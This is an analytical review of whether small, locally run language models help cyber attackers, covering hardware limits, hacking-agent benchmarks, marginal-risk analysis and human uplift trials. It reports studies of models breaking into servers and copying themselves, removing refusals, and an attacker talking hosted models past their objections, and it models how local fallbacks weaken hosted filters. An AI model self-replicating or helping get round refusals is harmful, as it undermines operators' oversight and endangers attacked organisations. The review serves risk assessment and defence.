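Small models know less than large ones. In April, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 overall but scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, while GPT-5 scored −10. The 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models cannot close this gap by reasoning for longer. Qwen3.5 27B made up for it on tests of agentic work, where it beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46. An attacker needs both factual knowledge and agentic ability, because a plan to break into a system is of little use if the model misremembers how the system works.

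Long tasks also need more memory, because the text in progress grows with every command and result. Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters assumes 8,000 tokens, but Epoch noted that reasoning models already averaged up to 20,000 in a single answer. Text of that length takes up about 16 GB, which reduces the largest model that fits on the card to about 25 billion parameters. Developers can reduce this memory use, and some small models now accept far longer texts. However, as Osman points out, a text within a model's official limit may not fit on a home machine.

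Software can also get around the memory limit by keeping most of a model on slower storage and loading parts when needed, though this usually makes the model much slower. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 GB of memory, but slowly. Edge0 (2026) says its own 145-billion-parameter model runs on a compatible laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory and generates more than 80 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 72.5 GB. If outside testers get the same results on demanding work, 40 billion parameters will no longer be a sensible ceiling for home use.

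Speed matters even for models that fit. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index. Writing them one after another at 200 tokens a second would take almost six days. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) gives that speed for Inkling 2 Mini, another small model, on two older gaming cards. Inkling 2 Mini is unusually fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. A data centre can spread the same work over many machines.

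Inkling 2 Mini also shows that a model can score well on benchmarks and still be unreliable. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, but ranked below it in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code and never edited a file. The test comes from Botmonster Tech, a small blog reporting early impressions, and a later update may fix the problem. Still, an agent that stops before changing anything can't complete a long task, however good its answers are.

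Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. On a 32-step task like AISI's simulated network, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 72% of the time, while one at 95% would finish 19% of the time. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but the same effect can leave a model far behind another on an attack even if the two score similarly on short questions. General scores are therefore a weak substitute for testing small models directly on hacking tasks.

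### When home hardware is already enough

These limits matter much less for abuse that consists of many short pieces of content. Puri estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and spear-phishing (phishing aimed at chosen people). Each simulation started from a real case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts around the Brexit referendum. Puri broke the case into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured what it took to generate each kind with models under 30 billion parameters. Puri then repeated the simulations, varying details such as the length of a post or a voice message.

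For most campaigns, a single chip could cover a large part of the estimated range. Puri used two chips for comparison: Apple's M2 Ultra, sold in desktop computers, and NVIDIA's V100, an old data-centre card. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the highest estimate for every campaign.

This shows that a lack of computing power would not stop someone from producing the material, which matters for laws that use computing power to measure risk. It does not show that the material would deceive anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns. Some of the cited studies tested small models, including one in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. But the evidence on spear-phishing comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model. Puri adds that several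 open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on LM Arena, but that ranking measures which answers users like and has little to do with fraud.

The simulation also covers only a campaign's content and leaves out other parts, such as the accounts it posts from and the means of collecting money. Its results don't apply to breaking into a network, where the model has to react to what it finds.

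### Forecasts for the frontier of 2026

Osman predicted in mid-2026 that a model equal to GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, and called this conservative. The densing law gives a similar date, since shrinking a model from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion, a factor of 18.6, would take about 15 months at the law's rate. By August 2026, more than a year before the date Osman predicted, Qwen3.8 27B was within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

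This may be partly because GLM-5.2's total size was a misleading starting point. The model uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and Epoch notes that models of this design perform worse than models of the same total size that use all their parameters. The difference in effective size between GLM-5.2 and a 27-billion-parameter model was therefore smaller than the difference in total size. Tuning to benchmarks may also be part of the explanation.

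Predictions for the frontier itself vary widely. Applying Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months to Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would put its general ability on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. Pateder's essay *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* gives a much later date. It considers laptops with prices from $1,000 to $5,000 and assumes that they will not improve. Its estimates are for equal benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

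The early end of Epoch's range has already passed for hacking. By October 2026, even GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, so no small open model could have. Kimi K3's exploit writing also lagged behind its general ability. If small models are uneven in the same way, one could match Mythos Preview's general scores in 2027 and still lack the hacking ability that made that model worrying. But Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and a developer that applied similar training to a small model could shorten the wait considerably.

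## How well do small models attack systems in tests?

Few researchers have tested how well models that fit on a home computer can hack. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* cites a survey of research on AI hacking in which only about a quarter of the papers evaluated local or small models. Most used GPT-4 or a similar hosted model, often to solve puzzles with hints in the prompt.

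Five studies published between September 2024 and September 2026 look at small models in some detail. Their best scores range from 11% to 94%. The lowest comes from an agent typing commands into a real operating system, and the highest comes from a simplified simulation, so the scores can't be ranked against each other.

### Small models with little help

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary Windows PC, using a software harness to connect it to standard security-testing tools. The target was a practice machine deliberately built with many security holes. The harness first scanned the target and ranked its network services, the programs that accept connections from other machines, by how promising they looked. The model then chose a command, the harness ran it and returned the output, and the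 cycle repeated for a limited number of attempts. A service counted as completed only if the attack produced a working command line on the target, and gathering useful information received no credit.

Over three runs of about four minutes each, the agent completed 6 of 55 tasks, or 10.9%. It got into the same two services every time and failed on all the others. In both successes, the scan results already pointed to one obvious action, and the model failed whenever it had to work out the next step itself.

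Even getting into those two services may not reflect the model's own ability. The harness had ranked the easiest one first, and the researchers never ran the harness without the model. They concede that a simple script following the same ranking would plausibly have got into both. Teachers have also used this family of practice machines since 2010, and step-by-step solutions are easy to find online, so the model may have reproduced solutions from its training data. Since the researchers tested only one model, its failures may not be typical of small models.

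*Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models under a strict memory limit. The models were compressed to 4 bits, took up less than 6 GB each, and ran on gaming graphics cards with 8 and 16 GB of memory. They attempted about a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player has to break into something to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from picoCTF, a competition created for high-school students, and the hardest would suit a junior security professional.

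With a plain harness, the smaller Gemma model solved 14% of the puzzles and the larger one 23%. Nordio and Lotto had tried five other small models but dropped them because, when quantized to 4 bits, they kept reasoning until they ran out of room for text. The published scores therefore cover only the two models out of seven that worked. Attempts averaged only about 2,500 tokens, while AISI allows up to 2.5 million per attempt in its own short tasks. The models could declare themselves stuck, and Nordio and Lotto suspect this made them give up too early on hard problems.

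### Hints, harnesses and best-of-three scores

Researchers at TU Wien greatly improved small models' scores on privilege escalation by adding hints and a better harness (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026, *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*). They set up 12 virtual Linux machines, planted one flaw in each, and gave the agent an ordinary account and up to 40 rounds to become administrator. The two small models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Llama sometimes refused the task, so the researchers used a version that did not.

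In some tests the agent also got a one-line hint naming the part of the system that had the flaw. In others it ran in an improved harness.

| Share of 12 cases solved | Basic harness | Basic harness and hints | Improved harness | Improved harness and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
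| GPT-4o mini (hosted) | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 42% | 67% | – | – |

For comparison, a human tester in earlier work solved 75% of the same cases without hints and 91% with them.

Each small model solved one case at first, no more than two with either hints or the improved harness alone, and eight with both. With hints alone, Qwen often looked in the right part of the system but failed to produce a working command. With the improved harness alone, the small models could exploit a flaw if they found it, but they seldom found one. The rise from 8% to 67% therefore depends on someone telling the model where to look.

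The hints in the experiment were always correct and always referred to the only planted flaw. Probst and colleagues reasonably defend the hints as realistic, because an attacker often has such information from earlier work on the target. But an attacker on an unfamiliar machine can't be sure that a hint is correct, or that the machine has a usable flaw at all.

The scoring also makes the models look more reliable than they were. Each model had three runs at each case, and the researchers counted a case as solved if at least one run succeeded. If a model solves a case with probability *p* in a single run, its chance of solving it at least once in three independent runs is

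1 − (1 − *p*)³

A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs. A best-of-three score of eight cases out of 12 could therefore mean anything from 8 successful runs out of 36 (22%) to 24 out of 36 (67%). In one variant of the harness with which Llama 3.1 8B solved eight cases, it solved at least three of the eight in only one of three runs. Best-of-three is a reasonable measure of what a model can do when failure has no consequences, but a poor guide when a failed attempt might alert someone.

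There were only 12 cases, so each one accounts for more than eight percentage points, and the researchers do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

Nordio and Lotto also found that a more elaborate harness helped, though how much depended on the model. The share of puzzles solved rose from 14% to 19% for the smaller Gemma model and from 23% to 39% for the larger one. Because the elaborate harness used more than three times as many tokens, they checked whether the plain harness would do as well with several attempts. The smaller model solved 20% of the puzzles within two attempts with the plain harness, so the elaborate one gave it no advantage over retrying. The larger model needed four or five attempts with the plain harness to match its result with the elaborate one.

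### Comparisons with hosted models

The small models did match GPT-4o, as Probst and colleagues report, but this result is weak evidence of how today's small and hosted models compare. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o because it was about as old as the small models, and hosted models had improved enormously by the time the study appeared in April 2026. GPT-4o also received only the hints, not the improved harness. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper hosted model that received both, solved 75% of the cases. The result does show that small models of that generation could do more than their first scores suggested.

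Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a more recent comparison, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether models could break into a vulnerable web server and start a working copy of a language model on it. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. Both hosted models came out before hosted models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026.

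These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it completed the task in only 15% of all attempts. With refusals counted, Qwen3.6-27B completed it in 27% and Opus 4.6 in 73%. The 33% rates also come from small samples, with 16 successes in 48 runs for Qwen and 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4, so each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%.

The models had slightly different tasks. They ran in different harnesses, and Qwen3.6-27B copied its own files while the hosted models copied those of a larger open-weight model, because the hosted models' own weights are not public. Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues point out that a model of this size falls within Epoch AI's limit for a gaming card, but they did not run it on one.

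Air and colleagues used easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details for the underlying server stored where real websites rarely keep them. The task also requires a server with a graphics card large enough to run the model, and few machines on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

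Newer and somewhat larger small models appear to do better than those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Let It Hack*, a study from the University of Portsmouth, reports that models with 14 and 32 billion parameters carried out several real exploits on a standard test system without human help. The security company MindFort ran Qwen3.8 27B on a single graphics card to look for flaws in web applications. According to MindFort's *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 for Cybersecurity*, the model produced 45 confirmed findings, as many as GPT-5.5. Most were of low severity, though, and the count gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a serious one. The test was also MindFort's own, and GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

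The fifth study is the oldest and the only one whose researchers trained their model specially for the task. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,641 questions and answers about a simulated network, many of them written by larger hosted models. They trained and ran it on one data-centre card with 32 GB of memory, as much as today's top gaming card has. In the simulation, the agent starts with control of one computer and must find a particular piece of data and send it out. On the easiest network, Hackphyr won 94% of its games and GPT-4 won 100%. On the hardest, which was unlike anything in Hackphyr's training examples, Hackphyr won 50% and GPT-4 won 82%.

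The simulation was much simpler than a real network. The agent could choose among only five kinds of action, and every permitted action worked every time. A program that chose actions at random won 41% of games on the easiest network but only 5% on the hardest, so Hackphyr's 50% on the hardest is better evidence of planning ability than its 94% on the easiest.

### How small models fail

Small models make the same mistakes across these studies. Probst and colleagues read records of failed runs and found commands too complicated to work, calls to tools that did not exist, and no consistent order of investigation. The models also repeated a few commands for most of a run, ignored useful information in the output, and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge even when asked directly. They also produced a lot of text, with Llama 3.1 8B writing nearly four times as much as GPT-4o mini.

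Small models found it especially hard to recover from mistakes. In the Virginia experiment, the harness detected when the agent was repeating itself and prompted it to change course, but the model often responded with the same command in slightly different words. It also misread failures as progress. After Hackphyr took an action that the rules did not allow, its next action was also invalid more than half the time. *AI Attackers in Your Pocket*, a summary by Stratosphere IPS, the research group behind Hackphyr, describes failed games in which the agent kept looking for services and never attacked one.

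Larger models make these mistakes too, but less often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models with the larger GLM-5.2 on ordinary command-line work, such as repairing software and setting up servers. None of the tasks were attacks, but an attacking agent also works through a command line. All three models repeated steps, departed from their instructions and checked their work poorly, and the small ones did so more often.

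Suvarna and colleagues then separated the ability to solve a task from the ability to recognise a solution. These are their results on the easier of two benchmarks:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in a single attempt | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Success rate when the model picks one of 32 finished attempts | 54% | 55% | 65% |
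| How far the model overestimated its chances, in percentage points | 38 | 22 | 13 |

Over 32 attempts, the small models came close to GLM-5.2, so many of their failures come from unreliability rather than a complete lack of ability. However, the models had trouble telling which attempts had worked. The third row uses one shared set of attempts, in which a perfect judge would have scored 85%. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. On another, it estimated its chance of success at 88% but failed every time.

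These two models are from the current generation, so the failures are not limited to the 2024 models in the Vienna study. But both are about a third the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and nobody has published a similar analysis for small models at the upper end of the range.

Probst and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovery, meaning finding a flaw in the first place. Several of their cases depended on secrets left in places such as settings files or command histories, and no model, including GPT-4o, solved any of these without a hint. In 7 of the 12 cases, the small models came across the flaw but ignored it or failed to use it. In one case, every model had the vulnerable program listed in its own output but went on to investigate others.

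Hints also caused mistakes. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B identified the right flaw but did not try to exploit it, because it treated the hint's wording as a warning.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

You et al. distinguish the claim that a local model can observe a system, choose an action and respond to the result without a hosted service or human involvement from the claim that the resulting agent is an effective attacker. Their experiment supports only the first claim. They still think feasibility matters more for security, because the surrounding software already works and the missing part, the model's reasoning, is improving fastest. They acknowledge that this is an expectation, not a result.

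How much the feasibility result means depends on what the experimenters supplied. In each of the five studies, they had done part of the attacker's work in advance:

| Study | What the agent received | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | A machine full of known holes, with its services already scanned and ranked | None |
| Probst and colleagues | An account on a machine with one planted flaw, and a hint in the best results | None |
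| Air and colleagues | The address of a server with one simple flaw | None |
| Nordio and Lotto | A puzzle known to have a solution, with a description | None |
| Rigaki and colleagues | Control of one computer, and five kinds of action that always worked | A simulated defender in half of the tests |

Real attackers do not know in advance that a flaw exists. They have to choose a target, find a way in and decide when to stop trying, and small models are weak at all three. The lack of defenders also limits tests on large models, including those on AISI's simulated networks.

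Rigaki and colleagues did test the effect of a defender, a simple program that checked for repeated or consecutive actions and, if there were too many, ended the game with some probability.

| Games won | Hackphyr, no defender | Hackphyr, defender | GPT-4, no defender | GPT-4, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest network | 94% | 60% | 100% | 83% |
| Middle network | 89% | 44% | 100% | 53% |
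| Hardest network | 50% | 23% | 82% | 36% |

Adding a defender cut Hackphyr's wins by between a third and just over half. Neither model's instructions told it to avoid detection, so an agent that was told to might have lost fewer. But the defender was far cruder than a security team. According to the subtitle of the group's summary, small models can "outsmart cyber defenses", but the 94% the summary reports comes from the games without a defender.

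An older kind of program with no language model did better than Hackphyr on the two easier networks. After 50,000 practice games, it won 78% and 71% of games against the defender, compared with Hackphyr's 60% and 44%. It had an advantage on these networks because it faced the same addresses in every game, while the language models faced new ones each time. It won no games on the hardest network, with or without a defender. Hackphyr's advantage was that it could cope with a network it had not seen before.

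Real security controls have a similar effect. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents can keep their access to a system after a break-in. On the same 128 tasks, switching on the system's standard built-in controls, with no human watching, cut the agents' success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Each agent had three tries at a task, so its success rate on a single try would have been no higher and probably lower. When a control blocked a command, the agents tended to treat this as an ordinary error and try almost the same command again. Researchers have also begun to test attacking agents against AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes such experiments on simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines.

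Small models could also score higher than they did in these tests. You et al. used a single model with no extra training for their harness, and the small models in the Vienna study were well over a year old when it came out. Many real networks are also poorly defended, so a test without defenders can be realistic. The experiments don't show how often a small model would find a usable flaw on such a network without someone pointing to it.

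You et al. argue that even a success rate of one in ten could be dangerous, because a program costs almost nothing to run again on thousands of machines, and small businesses, schools and local governments are the least likely to notice a clumsy attacker. Their results weaken this argument. The agent got into the same two services in every run and never into any other, so its successes were not random, and there is no sign that more runs on that machine would have gained anything. On other machines, it would likely succeed only where there was an equally obvious opening, which an ordinary scan would probably reveal without a language model.

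## How much do local models help an attacker who could use something else?

A model capable of breaking into a test machine by itself may still give a person little uplift. A model can also give uplift without being able to do the whole job. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a contestant who got stuck on an unfamiliar kind of problem. An AI assistant named the problem and explained the general approach, but did not produce the answer. A capability test would have scored the assistant at zero, but without its help, an occasional player would probably have given up.

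People can also make a model less effective. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest in which participants could use several of Anthropic's Claude models. Agents running on the same models with no human help outscored most of the human teams. The best agent would have come second, with 4,900 of 7,700 points, and cost less than $100 to run. People often limited what the models achieved by telling them too little or asking poor questions.

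Claims about how much models help attackers often rest only on what the models can do. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that open weights let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks otherwise beyond them. The main evidence is that DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge. That score doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) is explicit that "help" in its title means what AI does alone, not an improvement in human performance.

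Even true uplift overstates what a local model adds if the attacker has other tools to hand. Two differences therefore matter:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success unaided

marginal contribution = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Their worked example in cybersecurity was automated search for software flaws. The last column of the table applies these steps to a small local model.

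| Step | Searching for flaws with an open model (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) | Breaking into a small company with a small local model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states look for flaws automatically | Someone with a gaming PC attacks a poorly maintained server |
| 2. Existing risk | Skilled attackers already use automated tools | Free tools already exploit known flaws, and hosted models can do more |
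| 3. Existing defences | Layers of security, early patching, and rewards for reporting flaws | The same, if the company uses them. Account bans have no effect on a local model |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way | Some successes in laboratories, mostly against easy targets and without a comparison with ordinary tools |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | A patch works whatever tool the attacker uses, but someone has to install it |
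| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep investing, and the balance between attack and defence does not shift dramatically | Small models improve quickly, and nobody has measured how much they help people |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in their example to be low, and warned against assuming that closed models are safer, since hosts cannot always recognise misuse. They checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. These gaps leave the added risk unproven, though they do not make the studies wrong. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and hosted models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

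How much a local model helps depends heavily on what the attacker would otherwise use. Search engines already lead to descriptions of known flaws and to published exploits. Unlike a search engine, a local model can fit this information to the user's case and explain what went wrong. It also works offline, so no search company has a record of the questions. But small models have weak factual knowledge, so an attacker who needs an exact detail may do better with a search.

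Local models compare less well with ready-made tools. Fuzzers feed a program unusual input until it misbehaves, and Metasploit, a free testing kit, automates much of the work of attacking known flaws. Against an old, unpatched machine, these tools are probably more reliable than a model with 8 billion parameters. In the University of Virginia's test, a simple script would plausibly have got into both of the services that the model did. A model is more useful when no ready-made exploit fits. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's code, used to be helpless without it. Hosted agents can now write and run such code on demand.

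An attacker could also run a large open-weight model on a rented server. The model's developer cannot block them, and a long run of GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests cost only $46. A small model at home makes more sense for an attacker who cannot pay for a server or does not want to give a server company their details.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only threats somebody has already thought of, and that it does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so it cannot by itself settle whether to publish a model. A comparison made on release day can go out of date because users may train the model further, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes fixed triggers for repeating the evaluation.

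### How the blocking rate changes the answer

The comparison with hosted models is the hardest to make, because they are better but may refuse to help. An example with invented numbers shows what matters. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success unaided, 30% with a local model and 50% with a hosted model that cooperates. The host blocks 60% of such requests, and an attacker who is blocked carries on unaided. The hosted route is then worth

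(40% × 50%) + (60% × 20%) = 20% + 12% = 32%

With these numbers the hosted model is still slightly the better choice, despite blocking most requests. More generally, if *u* is the chance of success unaided, *l* the chance with the local model, *h* the chance with a cooperative hosted model and *b* the blocking rate, the local model wins when

*b* > (*h* − *l*) ÷ (*h* − *u*)

Here that is 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%. But attackers can use both models, trying the hosted one first and turning to the local one only if the host blocks them.

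| Requests blocked (invented) | Hosted model only | Local model only | Hosted first, local if blocked | Gain from having the local model as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0 points |
| 30% | 41% | 30% | 44% | 3 points |
| 60% | 32% | 30% | 38% | 6 points |
| 90% | 23% | 30% | 32% | 9 points |

At a blocking rate of 60%, the local model adds 10 points for someone who would otherwise work unaided and 6 points for someone who uses it as a fallback. Someone who switches to it from the hosted model loses 2 points. Since all three figures describe the same model, saying that a local model "helps attackers" means little without specifying what they would otherwise do.

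The table also shows how local models weaken other companies' safeguards. If a host raises its blocking rate from 60% to 90%, an attacker with no local model drops 9 points, from 32% to 23%. An attacker with a local model to fall back on drops 6 points, from 38% to 32%, so the fallback cancels a third of the stricter filter's effect.

Blocking rates vary widely in practice. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs in Palisade Research's server test. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case, documented by the security company OALABS, in which a hacker of doubtful skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past every objection. The blocking rate for him was close to zero, so a local model would have added nothing.

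Uren argues that the same hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Nobody has tested this, and in Palisade's experiment Qwen3.6-27B succeeded far less often than Opus 4.6. If Uren is right, the local model's main advantage would be secrecy, which the example leaves out because it counts only the chance of success. A host can answer a request but still record it and ban the customer later, so a cautious attacker might prefer a local model even at a blocking rate well below 67%.

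### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of the risk from a model that users can retrain.

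The researchers simulated a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They prepared a version that did not refuse requests and trained it further on 264 hacking puzzles. The study concentrated on the model with about 120 billion parameters because it was more capable than the 20-billion-parameter version OpenAI also released. The larger model needs about 60 GB of memory at 4 bits, so only the smaller one fits on a gaming card.

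Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, on any of the cyber tests. On five simulated networks, four of them easy, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

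Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. For hacking, that conclusion rests only on the comparison with o3. The study also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but in biology, not cybersecurity. It gave none of the three the extra training, so it probably understated what they could do. The comparison with o3 was still fair at the time, because o3 was a hosted model that was at least as good as gpt-oss and refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks.

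That comparison is now out of date for both open and hosted models. Open models have improved so much that Kimi K3 has completed AISI's 32-step network. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, also reports growing concern about cheaper and more efficient models. Hosted models have improved even more. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network where AISI had planted no attack route. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

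OpenAI now reserves its most permissive cyber model for verified users, so the best hosted model is no longer a realistic alternative for an anonymous criminal. Repeating the 2025 method with today's best hosted model as the baseline would therefore make an open release look safer than it is. A fairer baseline is what an unverified user can get a hosted model to do.

Wallace and colleagues also point out that a series of releases can each add little marginal risk but together reach a dangerous level. To take invented numbers again, ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points would take it from 20% to 50%. They therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive checks for open models that overtake the closed frontier, so an open model that stays a few months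 behind would never trigger them, however dangerous it and the closed models had become.

### Trials with people

None of this measures uplift directly, which requires giving some people a model and others none. RAND ran such a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It randomly split 157 people evenly into groups with and without AI. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered networks, operating systems and finding flaws. The AI group used hosted chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

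On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few participants. If the 157 participants were split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each group had about 39 people. If about half of each group finished, the difference in completion rates between two groups would have a standard error of about 11 points, so an 18-point gap could plausibly be chance.

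Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going but did not make them better at every later task. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures are not significant either, and because they cover only people who finished, the finishers in one group may have been unusually able.

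Safeguards hindered the AI users, though it is hard to say by how much. Half were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A local model that never refused would have spared them the delay but given them worse answers, and the trial cannot show which effect would be larger.

An older study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), did use an open-weight model. Its participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines, then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither change was significant, and no novice finished either challenge. Everyone used the model second, so they may have improved through practice, or rushed because they had a meeting afterwards. Llama 3 405B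 is also a large model, with parameters that take up more than 200 GB at 4 bits.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which people attacked systems with a small local model. The most useful trial would compare such a model with search engines and ordinary tools, and also with a hosted model whose safeguards were on. Without one, researchers can only estimate the effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from the risk with little or no use of AI, then uses benchmark scores, expert judgement and estimates from language models to predict how AI changes it. That baseline suits a question about AI as a whole, but it would credit local models with help that attackers could already get from a hosted one.

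The RAND result was soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a hosted agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no meaningful security advice and stepped in only when a process hung. One model benefited from progress that another had left on the target. Even so, anyone who could install an agent now had a way to solve challenges that nearly everyone with a chatbot had failed.

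The follow-up is a capability test, since no novices took part, but it changes what uplift means. A person using a chatbot has to understand the advice and carry it out, whereas someone with a good enough agent only has to start it. It is unclear whether a small local model is good enough. Tang and colleagues found that the score of the strongest agent software in their contest fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 3.5, so good software cannot make up for a weak model.

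### Novices or experts?

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues argue that low-skilled attackers stand to gain the most from these models, because an expert already knows how to do things like attack an unpatched server. They built a benchmark of eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might try, but it tests models, not people. The trials by RAND and Meta provide weak evidence for the same view. So does *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which followed a beginner learning to solve hacking puzzles with an AI agent and found that the agent made starting easier.

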